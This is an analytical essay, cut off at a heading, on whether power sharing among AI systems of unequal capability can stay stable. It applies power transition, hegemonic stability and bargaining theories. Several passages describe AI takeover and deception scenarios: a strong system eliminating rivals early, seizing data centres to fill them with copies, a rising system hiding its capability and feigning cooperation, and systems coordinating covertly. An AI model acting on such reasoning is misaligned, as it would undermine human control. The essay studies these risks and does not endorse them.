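# Whether power sharing among AI systems of unequal capability can stay stable

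## What it means for unequal AI systems to share power

AI systems share power when each keeps some control over decisions or resources that the others cannot simply take away. Whether such an arrangement can last when some systems are stronger than others, or grow faster, is an open question in AI governance. Nobody has yet observed AI systems sharing power on a large scale, so writers on the subject reason from wars and treaties between states, settlements after civil wars, bargaining theory, and experiments with AI models.

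A related question in AI safety is whether, if highly capable, power-seeking AI systems appear, one of them will shape the future alone or several will do so by cooperating and competing. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this the polarity problem. They tentatively think that several systems would be safer for people, because some might take humanity's side and because weak parties can have influence within a coalition, as small states do. But if the systems fight each other without end, people may die as bystanders. A good part of the case for having many systems therefore depends on whether they can coexist without constant fighting.

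### Who the parties are

The parties to a power-sharing arrangement are usually easy to identify when they are states, but not when they are AI systems. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imaginary assistant that offers to speed up a household's internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult another company's model. A cluster of small, cheap agents consults an outside mapping service and feeds data back to the larger models, which work out new settings together. Somewhere along the chain, an agent commits a crime by routing the traffic through a defence contractor's network. The number of actors in this example depends on whether one counts models, running copies or companies, or treats the whole swarm as one actor.

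Arbel and colleagues propose using goals to decide what counts as one AI agent. They picture identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a town where people blame Anna for whatever either of them does. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy so long as one of them prospers, the law has to treat them as one, because otherwise Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on. The same test applies to agreements, since a promise is worth something only if the system that later acts on it pursues the same goals as the one that made it. For this question, then, one AI system is a model together with its running copies, so far as they pursue the same goals, and two copies of one model working for rival armies count as two systems.

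Most of today's AI systems act for the company that built them or for the firm, person or state that uses them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, concludes that if an AI is a tool with no goals of its own, the real party to any bargain is whoever controls it. Power sharing among such systems is therefore power sharing among the companies and states that control them. A system that acted for itself would itself be a party to the bargain, with its own reasons to keep or break it.

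The line between the two is blurred. Arbel and colleagues argue that present-day agents already make countless decisions that no person reviews, and that they pursue a task as they understand it, which is never quite what the user or the developer had in mind. This seems to describe agents accurately, but an agent that departs from its instructions in this way is still very different from one that holds computing power and allies for its own purposes. Most claims about such independent systems are forecasts.

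### Capability and the forms of sharing

Capability here means what a system can bring about when others oppose it. It depends on skill at reasoning or programming, but also on computing power, money, allies, and access to networks and machines. A brilliant system on rented computers may be weaker than a less skilled one whose owner has a data centre and a friendly government. Test scores are therefore a poor guide to capability in this sense, yet the measured gaps between current models are largely gaps in test scores. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that there is no obvious way to convert a percentage on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a conflict.

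The question of sharing power also stops being meaningful when the gap in power is too large. Goldstein applies strategic models of conflict only to a wide middle range of power. People do not bargain with the ants whose hill they step on, because the stronger side's losses from conflict shrink towards nothing as the gap widens.

Research on civil wars has a fairly developed list of what parties can share. *Institutionalizing Peace* (Hartzell and Hoddie 2003) examined 38 civil wars that ended in negotiation between 1945 and 1998, and sorted the ways rivals shared or divided power into four types: political, territorial, military and economic. The civil war examples below come from *Managing Conflict after Civil War* (Hoddie 2014). The AI counterparts are analogies.

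| Form | After a civil war | Among AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Bosnia and Herzegovina's three-person presidency, with one member for each main community | Votes or vetoes over joint decisions |
| Territorial | A self-governing region on the Philippine island of Mindanao | Separate domains, with one system running a power grid, say, and another a port |
| Military | One mixed army in South Africa; separate armies in Bosnia | Joint or separate control of cyberweapons and of the means to shut a system down |
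| Economic | A share of the income from Mindanao's natural resources for its local government | Fixed shares of computing power, energy or money |

A party that is promised a share of power may not actually get it. Hoddie reports that 16 peace agreements between 1980 and 1996 promised military power sharing, and that the parties fully carried out the promise in only half of them. This is why the definition of power sharing requires control that the others cannot simply take away, which rules out a veto that the strongest system can switch off at will.

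*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), sets the stricter condition that each system has only partial power over the world and none can destroy or control another. This excludes the hard case, because when systems are unequal, one may well be able to destroy or control the others. Whether power sharing lasts then depends on whether that system has a reason to do so.

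### Stability and polarity

An arrangement is stable if no member able to overturn it would gain by doing so, even after foreseeable changes in capability. In the bargaining model of war, which Goldstein applies to AI, two parties divide a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the pot and the winner takes the rest. A party with a chance *p* of winning can therefore expect *p*(1 − *d*) from a fight.

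Suppose the stronger of two AI systems would win a fight seven times in ten, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the resources they share. The stronger system can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the original total from fighting, and the weaker one 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. A 60–40 division in favour of the stronger system gives both more than that, so neither gains by overturning it. An equal division fails because the stronger system would get only 0.5, less than it expects from fighting. If the stronger system grows until it would win nine times in ten, it can expect 0.72 from a fight, and the 60–40 division fails too. If both systems could foresee that growth, the division was not stable even at the start.

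Older writers on international politics defined stability by results. *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) defined it as the probability that a system of states keeps its essential features, no single nation comes to dominate, most members survive, and no large war breaks out. An arrangement can do well by that measure for years through luck, or because the member that could gain by breaking it has not noticed, and still be unstable in the sense used here.

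Polarity is the number of systems that can shape outcomes against opposition. A unipolar world has one such system, and a multipolar world has several, which may or may not be equal. Two rivals are at parity if they are roughly equal. A system has a preponderance if it is much stronger than the others but still unable to ignore them.

### Lasting sharing, conflict and dominance

A power-sharing arrangement among unequal AI systems can last, break down into conflict, or give way to dominance by one system. Conflict might mean sabotage and the theft of computing power as easily as open war. One outcome can also lead to another, since a conflict may leave a single winner, or exhausted rivals may negotiate again.

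Dominance comes in degrees. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which is about states armed with AI, distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", where one state can subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", where every rival's fate depends on that state's will. Almost any AI system, whatever its aims, also has a reason to seize dominance early. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein observe that a sufficiently powerful system would find it useful to remove any other agent able to stop its plans, and that this would be easiest while the others could not yet defend themselves.

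But a stronger system could also come to dominate without a fight, by outbidding the rest for energy, chips and materials until they control nothing that matters. Mohseni, who writes about humanity facing a far more capable AI, makes this point by distinguishing what the weaker side had before it met the stronger from what it would have if talks between them broke down. Bargaining protects only what a side would have after a breakdown.

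Suppose a weak AI system earns 10 units on its own, and then a strong one appears that could outbid it for electricity and leave it with 6. The weak system will accept any deal worth more than 6, its breakdown payoff. If it gets 7, both sides have agreed freely and neither has attacked the other, but the weak system is 3 units worse off than if they had never met. In Mohseni's model, as the stronger side's bargaining power nears its maximum, the weaker side ends up with its breakdown payoff or the least that keeps it doing useful work, whichever is higher. If the stronger side can buy what it needs from any of several identical suppliers, each supplier gets only its breakdown payoff, however badly the buyer needs the goods. Several weak AI systems offering the same service would be in the same position.

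Mohseni gives an example from farming of decline without war. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. So an arrangement among unequal systems may be peaceful, and even stable in the sense defined above, but still bad for its weaker members.

### Why borrow from the study of states

States are the best-documented case of several powerful actors with no ruler above them. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a ruler rather than disorder. States also grow at uneven rates, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides have counted uneven growth and the resulting shifts of power among the causes of war. AI systems of unequal capability could be in the same position, and they could also leave it abruptly. The same paper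 warns that a state with a decisive advantage in AI, meaning a lead large enough to disable all rivals permanently, could turn anarchy into hierarchy.

A better reason for borrowing this theory is that much of it does not depend on human nature. It explains outcomes by the incentives each side faces: what it can win by force, what it has reason to hide, and which promises it would later want to break. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI agents. Bargaining can fail because each side gains by keeping its strength or aims private. Smarter agents will not necessarily avoid this failure, because it comes from incentives rather than a lack of skill.

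The comparison to treaties between states fits best when rival states control the AI systems. Two companies in one country are subject to its courts and government, and so are their AI systems as long as people can enforce the law on those systems. A settlement within a state may be a closer model for them than a treaty between states.

### Where the likeness may fail

AI systems differ from states in at least six ways that matter for stability. The claims below about how these differences affect stability are mostly inferences, because hardly anyone has been able to measure those effects.

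An AI system with spare computing power can run another copy of itself, whereas a state that wants a second army has to raise and train one. An AI system's strength therefore depends on its hardware, and one that captures a data centre can fill it with its own copies at once, which works against stability. Copying may also help stability, because a system with hidden copies is hard to destroy and there is less to gain from a surprise attack on it. Copying also leads to selection. Mohseni models a population in which variants multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Restrained variants leave a share to others, while grasping variants leave nothing. The grasping variants spread unless their expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the fraction of resources they then lose, is at least as large as the share that restrained variants give up. If restrained systems leave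 a fifth to others and monitors catch half of the offenders, each offender caught must forfeit at least two-fifths of what it has. Mohseni has people in mind as the recipients of the share, but the calculation is the same for weaker AI systems.

States rarely merge, and a state that joins an alliance can still desert it. Two AI systems might one day merge outright by building a successor that pursues a compromise between their goals and handing everything over to it. This would probably make relations between the two more stable, since they would no longer need to trust each other. But it would probably make relations with other systems less stable. A third system could be alarmed to suddenly face one opponent with the strength of both and no alliance to break up.

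Rapid growth in capability mainly makes power sharing less stable, because it leaves a declining party little time to build up its strength, find allies or negotiate. Goldstein lists three sources of rapid change: steady gains from more data and computing power, abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger, and AI that improves AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how an early lead in AI may speed up development of the next generation, so a small inequality can widen by itself. Growth that is fast but even would do less harm, since the odds of winning would hardly change.

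An AI system's intentions could conceivably be read directly, unlike those of a rival state, and its goals could conceivably be edited. One idea in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that sets out how the model should behave. If other countries could check such a commitment, it would do more for stability than most treaties. They cannot do so at present, because training sometimes fails to produce the behaviour a specification describes, and countries still lack the technical means to verify each other's systems. Arbel and colleagues note that anyone with access can look at the billions of numbers that make up a model, but almost nobody can tell what they mean. Editable goals also make trust harder, since an owner who can write restraint into a system before an inspection can remove it afterwards.

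Every AI system runs on hardware that people build, power and cool. Wu counts this among the limits that would slow a leading system down and give its rivals time to catch up. It also gives people leverage over all the systems at once, and engineers might build guarantees into the chips so that AI development leaves the balance of power among major states roughly unchanged. All of this favours stability. But the leverage belongs to whoever controls the chips and the electricity, which gives others a reason to seize them. It would also weaken as AI and robots learned to build and maintain the hardware without people.

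The last difference is that the boundaries between AI systems may be less clear than those between states. Unlike a treaty, an AI agreement might not have named parties. *The Pando Problem*, a forum essay on AI individuality, notes that one set of model weights can support both a polite, helpful character and a sly, mischievous one. A deal with one need not bind the other. Nominally separate systems might also share a goal and coordinate without anyone's permission, so three apparent votes could really be one. Visible borders also help states to limit wars. Goldstein cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that armies can stop at a coastline without communicating, because both sides see it as the obvious place to stop. AI systems may hold no territory and so lack such stopping places. Blurred boundaries mostly make power sharing less stable. The exception is when two apparent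 rivals want the same thing and so have nothing to fight about, although a third party may then have more to fear.

### Four views

The study of war and order offers four main answers to when unequal powers can live together.

- According to power transition theory, the danger is greatest when a rising challenger draws level with the leader, and a clear inequality is safer.
- According to hegemonic stability theory, order lasts while one member, the hegemon, is strong enough to make and enforce rules for the rest without having abolished them.
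- According to balance-of-power theory, several rivals keep each other in check, because the others build up their strength or join forces when one of them threatens to dominate.
- According to the theory of commitment problems, inequality as such does little harm, and agreements break when power shifts fast, because a side that will soon be stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms.

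## The view that near-equality brings conflict: power transition theory

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*. He argued that peace is safest when one state is clearly the strongest, and that a major war becomes likely when a fast-growing, discontented rival has almost caught up. The older balance-of-power theory holds nearly the opposite, that equality keeps the peace because states are reluctant to attack rivals as strong as themselves. If Organski's theory also holds for AI systems, a wide gap in capability is safer than a narrow one, and helping the second-strongest system catch up may make conflict more likely.

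### From hierarchy to war

Organski pictured world politics as a pyramid, with one dominant state at the top, the great powers just below it, and weaker states filling the rest. The dominant state uses its strength to build an order, a set of institutions, rules and habits that serves its interests and keeps relations among the other states steady. It doesn't always need force to maintain this order. Rauch points out in *Beyond Peace and War* that the dominant state and its allies hold extra votes in international organisations, so they can often get their way by ordinary procedure. States that do well under the rules support them, and the dominant state can ignore complaints from those that do badly for as long as they are weak.

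In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler (1981; first published 1980) argue that conflict comes from uneven growth. They trace differences in national power to size, economic productivity and a government's ability to draw resources from its society. Countries develop at different times, so a latecomer may reach full strength after the leader and its friends have written the rules and divided the benefits. They seldom offer the newcomer more than a small share. The newcomer expects to keep growing, feels entitled to a higher place, and eventually becomes strong enough to fight for one. It fights to rewrite the rules and gain benefits that match its strength.

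Suppose three AI systems share a group of data centres. The strongest wrote the rules when the other two were small, and gave itself 60 per cent of the chips and a veto over new construction. The others accept this because they would lose a fight. Then one of them finds a better training method and becomes nearly as capable as the leader, while its share of the chips stays at 20 per cent. A power transition theorist would expect that system to challenge the leader at about that time. The third system may have just as many complaints, but is still too weak to act on them.

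Organski and Kugler contrast power transition theory with the balance-of-power model, in which a state can do little to increase its own strength and so has to win allies or break up its opponents' alliances. AI systems seem closer to power transition theory on this point, because more chips or better training can make a system much stronger without gaining allies.

Organski's pyramid covered the whole world, although most states never compete for the top of it. In *Regions of War and Peace*, Lemke (2002) studied smaller pyramids in Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America, each with its own local leader. Lemke concluded that parity and dissatisfaction are associated with war in all these regions, but more strongly in some than in others, probably because the regions had developed unequally. DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, had already judged an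 earlier version of this idea to be real progress for the theory.

AI systems could form local hierarchies too. A system that is well behind the leader overall might be close to it at running power grids or finding flaws in software, and under Lemke's version of the theory, that is where one would look for conflict. But comparing one leader with one challenger leaves out a lot when there are many parties. 9DASHLINE's *The problem is not a power transition* makes this complaint about applying the theory to the United States and China. For example, a challenger with a capability of 70 and an ally with 30 can together match a leader with 100, though neither is near parity alone.

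### How close counts as parity

Most power transition theorists measure a state's power by multiplying its population, its output per person and its political capacity (the government's ability to draw on society's resources). Greve and Levy (2017), in *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War*, note that population times output per person is gross domestic product, so the formula is GDP times political capacity. For an AI system, one might multiply the number of running copies by the work each copy can do and by the share of that work the system can direct to its own ends. The last factor would be close to zero for a system whose owner decides almost everything it does. This is only an analogy, and it has no accepted method of measurement.

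A political science preprint, *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), also starts from the population, economy and political capacity of states. It concerns the rivalry between the United States and China, so it treats AI as a tool of states, not a party with power of its own. Its main claim is that AI changes the sources of national power, so scholars are wrong to treat it as a single new capability or a matter for one sector. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements.

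Suppose a challenger has 70 per cent of the leader's power, and AI then does as much work there as a fifth more people would, while also making everyone a fifth more productive. The challenger's power would rise by 44 per cent (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), bringing it to just over 100 per cent of the leader's if the leader gained nothing. If both countries gained equally, the challenger would still be at 70 per cent.

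By the definition that Greve and Levy report, parity begins when the challenger has 80 per cent of the leader's power. The usual upper limit is 120 per cent, when the old leader has 83 per cent of the new leader's power. Both figures are conventions, and the theory does not imply a sharp change in danger at either one. They can still be used to work out how long a dangerous period would last.

Suppose a leading AI system has a capability of 100 that grows by 5 per cent a month, and a challenger has a capability of 70 that grows by 12 per cent a month. After *t* months, the ratio of the challenger's capability to the leader's is 0.7 × (1.12 ÷ 1.05)^*t*. The table compares this case with one in which the challenger grows by 6 per cent a month.

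| Point reached by the challenger | Growing at 12 per cent | Growing at 6 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent of the leader, where the band begins | After about 2 months | After about 14 months |
| Level with the leader | After about 5½ months | After about 38 months |
| 120 per cent of the leader, where the band ends | After about 8 months | After about 57 months |
| Time spent inside the band | About 6 months | About 43 months |

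These times depend only on the two systems' relative growth rates. If the challenger grew by 51 per cent a month and the other system by 50 per cent, the challenger would take about five years to cross the band, even though both would change enormously in that time.

It is unclear whether a fast crossing is safer than a slow one. If the risk of war were 1 per cent in every month inside the band, the total risk would be about 6 per cent for the fast crossing and 35 per cent for the slow one. But a rapid rise may make each month more dangerous, because the parties have less time to renegotiate. The two crossings would be equally risky if the monthly risk in the fast one were about 6.6 per cent rather than 1 per cent. Organski described challengers as states that have often grown rapidly, but the 80 per cent threshold does not depend on speed. This is the sharpest difference between power transition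 theory and the theory of commitment problems, in which speed is the main danger.

### Why parity alone is not enough

In Rauch's account of the theory, parity gives a challenger the opportunity to fight and dissatisfaction gives it the willingness. A satisfied state at parity has little reason to risk a costly war over rules it already likes, while a dissatisfied state far below parity would lose. Greve and Levy report that some versions of the theory treat each condition as strictly necessary for a major war, while in others the conditions only make war more likely. Even the stricter versions do not specify what else has to happen before a war starts. Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, note that Organski predicted China's rise in *World Politics* but was cautious about predicting a great war between China and the United States.

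Theorists mostly agree on how to define parity, but they have had much more trouble with dissatisfaction. Their most common method is to compare states' alliances, assuming that a challenger with the same allies as the leader has similar interests. Greve and Levy object that countries with strong common interests may not bother with a formal alliance. Other researchers look at arms build-ups, although a contented state will also arm itself when its rival does. Still others use interest rates, reasoning that a state with high borrowing costs will struggle to develop and will resent the order. But high rates may equally reflect an expectation of war, which can occur even between satisfied states. None of these methods measures the gap between the benefits a state receives and those it thinks it deserves, which Greve and Levy consider central to dissatisfaction.

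Greve and Levy looked for that gap directly in one case, the war of 1894–95 between Japan and China. Japan had modernised its economy and army while China resisted change. Japan's leaders disliked Japan's place in a regional order with China at the top, saw China's control over Korea as a threat, and wanted the Western powers to recognise Japan as a great power. The two countries had gone through several crises, but Japan decided on war only after it reached parity with China. This fits the theory well, but it is a single case, which Greve and Levy chose because it illustrates the theory.

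They also found that Japanese beliefs changed as Japanese power grew. Parity and dissatisfaction may therefore not be independent conditions, because growth can produce both the grievance and the means to act on it. The same could happen under an agreement that fixes each AI system's share of resources. In the example above, the challenger starts with 70 of the 170 units of capability, or 41 per cent, so a 41 per cent share of the computing power might look fair to everyone. When the challenger draws level, it has half of the capability but still only 41 per cent of the computing power. By the time it leaves the band, it has 55 per cent of the capability.

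### What "dissatisfied" could mean for an AI system

When an AI system acts for a company or a state, the dissatisfied party is that company or state. For a system with its own aims, dissatisfaction might mean that the current rules block one of its goals, as when the others veto an experiment it wants to run. It might also mean having too few chips, or too little say in joint decisions, to achieve its goals.

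A system could be dissatisfied in either way and never act on it. Political scientists call wanting or trying to change the existing order "revisionism". In a review of definitions of the term, Zhang describes one scheme that separates revisionist preferences from revisionist strategies. An AI system might prefer different rules but keep obeying the current ones because its training or its owner prevents it from doing anything else.

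Greve and Levy put a lot of weight on status, which probably matters less here. An AI system has no obvious reason to care about rank for its own sake, unless it learned to in training. It would want a vote as a means to its other goals.

Whether any share would be enough matters more. A system that needs a certain amount of computing power to do its job will be satisfied once it has it, but a system that can always use more will be dissatisfied with every division. The second system would therefore meet both of the theory's conditions whenever it came near parity.

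A leader with such unlimited goals is a bigger problem for the theory. Organski claims that inequality is peaceful, but he assumes that the leader is happy with an order it made for itself. If the leader would rather have everything, the weaker systems are in danger long before any of them nears parity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe such a leader when they argue that a powerful AI system would gain by removing its rivals early. Rauch makes a milder objection about states. A leader's interests may diverge from the order it built, and the United States has arguably broken the rules of its own order many times.

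Outsiders could try to detect dissatisfaction in AI systems as researchers do with states, by watching which partners a system chooses or how quickly it builds up its defences. The results would be just as ambiguous, since a satisfied system would also harden its servers if it expected an attack. Inspecting a system's goals directly would be better, if anyone learns how to do that reliably.

Satisfaction on both sides may not only prevent war but also lead countries to integrate. Efird's *From war to integration* uses relative power, hierarchy and joint satisfaction to explain why some countries fight while others integrate, and reports that tests covering two centuries support the explanation. By this reasoning, two satisfied AI systems at parity might pool their resources.

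### Who attacks first, and when

Organski and Kugler expect the weaker side to attack, because the challenger has a reason to overturn the leader's order and the leader does not. Greve and Levy see a theoretical problem with this. A challenger that attacks while it is still behind will probably lose, and it would have better odds if it waited. The leader can see this too, so it has a reason to attack first, while it is still ahead.

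If each AI system's chance of winning equalled its share of their combined capability, the challenger would have a 44 per cent chance on entering the parity band and a 55 per cent chance on leaving it. In the fast-growth example, a six-month wait would shift those ten or so percentage points from the leader to the challenger, so the leader would have more reason to act quickly.

However, leaders often miss their chance. Duan argues in *Power transition in process* that an established power has trouble telling which rising state will become a challenger, partly because a rising state may be accommodating while it is weak to avoid early hostility. An AI system that expected to overtake the leader would have the same reason to seem cooperative, and perhaps to hide how capable it had become. This helps explain why leaders hold back, but not why a challenger would attack early. A challenger might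 do so if it thought its growth was about to stop, for example because its rivals were preparing to cut off its supply of chips.

The dispute about timing follows from the dispute about who attacks. If the weaker side attacks, the war should come before the overtaking, and if the challenger waits for good odds, it should come afterwards. The theory's range for near-equality, 80 to 120 per cent, allows for both, which makes the theory hard to refute on this point. DiCicco and Levy see signs of degeneration in how its supporters have handled the timing of wars, who starts them and what mechanism causes them. Roughly, a theory degenerates when its supporters patch it to fit awkward facts without getting new predictions from it.

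Supporters have tried to fill these gaps. *Parity and War*, Kugler and Lemke's collection of studies building on *The War Ledger*, includes models that use game theory and other mathematical methods to formalize Organski's propositions. Measurement may also explain part of the puzzle about timing. A country can overtake the leader in economic output years before its navy catches up, so a war that follows the economic overtaking may still begin at military parity. An AI system could likewise surpass its rival at programming while the rival still controlled more machines.

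### Why some overtakings were peaceful

The United States overtook Britain economically in the late nineteenth century, and the two countries did not go to war over it. The theory's natural explanation is that the United States was satisfied with the order Britain led. This may be true, but the reasoning can easily become circular. If the only evidence that a rising state was satisfied is that it did not fight, no peaceful overtaking could count against the theory.

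Rauch argues instead that the United States had the resources to lead but not yet the will. Rauch defines this "will to power" as how active a state is abroad, whether it has a plan for the international order, and how ready it is to use force. A rising state without it "eschews" the transition if it is satisfied with the existing order and "misses" it if it is dissatisfied. The United States kept out of European politics long after it had become the strongest country on paper. If Rauch is right, the American case is weak evidence that a determined challenger can overtake the leading state peacefully.

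The will to challenge can also appear later, and a missed transition is the more worrying kind because the grievance remains. A very capable AI system might stay within its assigned tasks because its developers trained it to. If a new owner retrained it, it could become a challenger almost at once, even if its capability did not grow.

Britain's own choices also mattered. Holmes (2014) describes a bargain from around 1900 under which the Royal Navy went home and the United States agreed to look after British interests in the Western Hemisphere. Germany was much closer and had a strong navy, and the British could not make out its intentions under the Kaiser. They therefore planned for what Germany could do, and a naval arms race followed. Britain probably gave way to a rising United States partly because it feared a rising Germany more.

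This account is compatible with power transition theory, since concessions are one way to keep a challenger satisfied, but it makes satisfaction depend partly on what the leader does. Rauch draws a similar lesson for policy, warning that opposing a rising state that is not yet dissatisfied may make it dissatisfied.

Britain and the United States later formalized their naval equality in a treaty. *A Tale of Two Hegemons* (Schake, 2017) describes the naval conference that opened in Washington in 1921, where they agreed with Japan, France and Italy to build no new capital ships, the largest class of warship, for ten years. The five countries also agreed to reduce their fleets to fixed ratios, which made the British and American battle fleets equal.

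A leading AI system, or the people who control it, could try the same approach by offering a rising system more chips or votes before it reached parity. This would work only if there were a limit to what the rising system wanted. Otherwise, each concession would bring it to parity sooner and leave it just as dissatisfied.

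## The view that one dominant system keeps order: hegemonic stability theory

While power transition theorists take the leader's order as given and ask when a rival will attack it, hegemonic stability theorists ask who will maintain order at all. They answer that one member will, if it is so much larger than the rest that it benefits even when it does all the work itself. Among AI systems, this would make a clear leader useful to the weaker ones. The arrangement would be in trouble once the leader became unable or unwilling to maintain order.

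### Kindleberger on the 1930s

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger proposed the idea in *The World in Depression* (1973). Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, retell the central episode, a banking crisis that began in Vienna in 1931 and spread to Berlin, then to London and New York. German banks had deposits in Vienna, London banks had lent to German firms, and no country stepped in to stop the panic.

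Kindleberger thought the world economy had needed a country willing to keep its market open to goods that nobody else was buying, lend abroad when other lenders drew back, and supply cash in a panic. Britain had done these things before 1914 but no longer had the means, while the United States had the means but did not yet see the job as its own. Each government then protected its own economy, and all of them were worse off. So on Kindleberger's account a leader has to be willing as well as strong. The most capable AI system might have no interest in keeping order among the others, or its owner might forbid it to try.

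The political scientist Stephen Krasner applied a similar argument to trade. His main hypothesis, according to Middlebury's *Hegemonic stability theory*, is that a hegemon creates incentives for other states to accept open trade. The usual reason a hegemon would want this, according to Hausken and Plümper's *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* (1996), is that it has the most efficient producers and so gains most from open markets. It can also punish countries that close theirs.

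### Why one member may pay for everyone

Economists call something a public good if its supplier cannot keep anyone from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Clean air is the standard example. Everyone wants such a good but would like somebody else to pay for it.

Suppose four AI systems share a network. Keeping order on it takes 30 units of resources a year and gives the four a total benefit worth 100. If one system gets half of the benefit, it gains 50 units and comes out 20 ahead, even if it contributes all 30 itself. But if each system gets a quarter, any system that kept order alone would contribute 30 units to gain 25. None of them will do it, so all four go without order, even though the total benefit would be more than three times the resources required. With these figures, a system keeps order alone only if it gets more than 30 per cent of the benefit.

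Inequality solves the problem here, but it also produces an odd distribution in which the large system ends up with 20 and the three small ones with 50 between them. Economists have noticed the same pattern in alliances, where the largest member tends to carry more than its share of the cost.

The theory's weak point is its assumption that the four equal systems cannot cooperate. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, argues that a small group often can, and that a hegemon's decline may leave the group as a whole better off. The table shows what happens if some of the four split the cost.

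| Systems that pay | Each payer ends up with | Each non-payer ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | −5 | 25 |
| Two | 10 | 25 |
| Three | 15 | 25 |
| Four | 17.5 | – |

Two contributors are enough, and neither has a reason to stop, because the other would then stop too and both would get nothing. A group of three is less stable, because the other two would still gain by continuing if one stopped, and the one that stopped would get 25 instead of 15. So the group tends to shrink to the smallest number that can still gain by contributing.

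Deciding which two systems will contribute is hard, because each would much rather leave it to the others. Hausken and Plümper modelled this problem with the United States, the European Community and Japan, using the size of each economy as a measure of its interest in a stable world economy. In 1960 the three produced 50, 35 and 5 per cent of the rich countries' output, and the model gives them benefits from stability of 5, 3.5 and 0.5. With the cost of providing stability set at 4.2, the United States could provide it alone and still gain 0.8. By 1975 the shares were 40, 35 and 15 per cent, and the United States would have lost 0.2 by providing it alone.

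The United States and the Community could still share the cost. Coordination would raise the total to 6.6, or 3.3 each, leaving them 0.7 and 0.2 ahead. But there was now a second stable outcome in which nobody contributed, because no country would gain by contributing alone. Hausken and Plümper therefore expect a gap in contributions after a hegemon's decline, while the old leader and the former free riders argue over how to divide the cost. They chose the cost figures, so the model only illustrates a mechanism. Still, such a gap seems a serious worry for AI systems, because if their relative strength changes in months, the successors may have very little time to agree on who contributes.

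### Benevolent and coercive leaders

Snidal also points out that writers on hegemony have two different kinds of leader in mind. A benevolent leader pays for order and leaves everyone better off, while a coercive leader makes the others pay. In the example, the leader with half of the benefit could charge the other three a total of 30, which would leave it with 50 and them with 20. If it charged them 50, it would keep 70 and they would gain nothing from the order. If it charged more than that, they would stay only if forced. All of these arrangements could last equally long if the weaker systems could not overturn them.

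A leader's threats may be less useful than they look. In *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, Eichengreen (1987) modelled countries that can cheat on a monetary agreement by devaluing their currencies. A country that cheats gains output at the other's expense but damages the system, and each country suffers from that damage in proportion to its size.

Suppose a small AI system gets a tenth of the benefits of a shared agreement and the leader gets the rest. The small system cheats, taking 10 units from the leader and doing 40 units of damage overall. It bears only a tenth of that damage, or 4 units, so it comes out 6 ahead. The leader could retaliate and win back the 10, but this would do another 40 units of damage, and the leader would bear 36 of them, so it does better to tolerate the cheating. If the two systems were the same size, the cheater would bear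 20 units of damage to gain 10, so it would lose by cheating.

In Eichengreen's model, a system is most likely to hold together when its members are similar in size, which is nearly the opposite of what hegemonic stability theory predicts. But this result depends on punishment hurting everyone, including the punisher. A leading AI system might be able to cut one offender off from chips or electricity with almost no harm to itself, which would make its threats believable.

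### Uneven growth and hegemonic war

Eichengreen also observes that, historically, a hegemon that stabilises the system tends to weaken its own ability to keep doing so. This observation may matter more in the long run.

The arithmetic above shows one way this could happen. Suppose the leader starts with 50 units of capability and the other three systems have 50 between them, benefits are divided in proportion to capability, and every system reinvests its gains. After one year the leader has added 20 units and the others 50, so the leader's share of the total has fallen from 50 to 41 per cent. It falls to 34 per cent after the second year and 27 after the third. The leader then gains less from order than the 30 units it uses to maintain it, so it stops maintaining it. Making the others contribute would prevent this, so a leader that wants to stay ahead has a reason to turn coercive.

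Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, argues that war can follow when the order no longer fits the distribution of power, a theory he traces to Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta. A stable system has a clear hierarchy and an unchallenged leader, and small states can rise and fall within it without much trouble. Over time, one subordinate state grows much faster than the others. Its territory, prestige and economic position lag behind its strength, and the lesser states gather around it or around the leader. A small incident can then start a hegemonic war, which decides who will lead and on what terms.

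In Gilpin's account, growth is uneven because the sources of power change. Sparta's strength came from farming and a land army. After the wars with Persia, ships, trade and money mattered more, and Athens had reorganised itself to exploit them. Sparta could not easily follow, since its economy depended on slave labour and its leaders feared a slave revolt. A leading AI system could be stuck in a similar way. If its advantage came from a huge stock of chips, and a rival found a training method that needed far fewer, those chips would no longer give it much of an advantage.

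A mistaken belief that a rival is gaining power can be as dangerous as a real gain. Some historians think Athenian power had already peaked when the Peloponnesian War began, but the Spartans believed it was still rising and preferred to fight while they had the advantage. AI systems that judge each other by test scores could easily make the same mistake.

Gilpin regards Organski's power transition theory as an elaboration of the same idea, and both agree that the danger grows as a challenger catches up. But Gilpin does not try to predict which side will attack, when the war will come or who will gain from it. The gain can go to a third state, as when Macedon took over Greece after Athens and Sparta had exhausted each other. Gilpin calls his own theory limited and incomplete, and better at explaining past wars than at making testable predictions. He also thinks that most wars are not hegemonic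 and come from ordinary distrust and escalation.

### Whether the rules can outlast the leader

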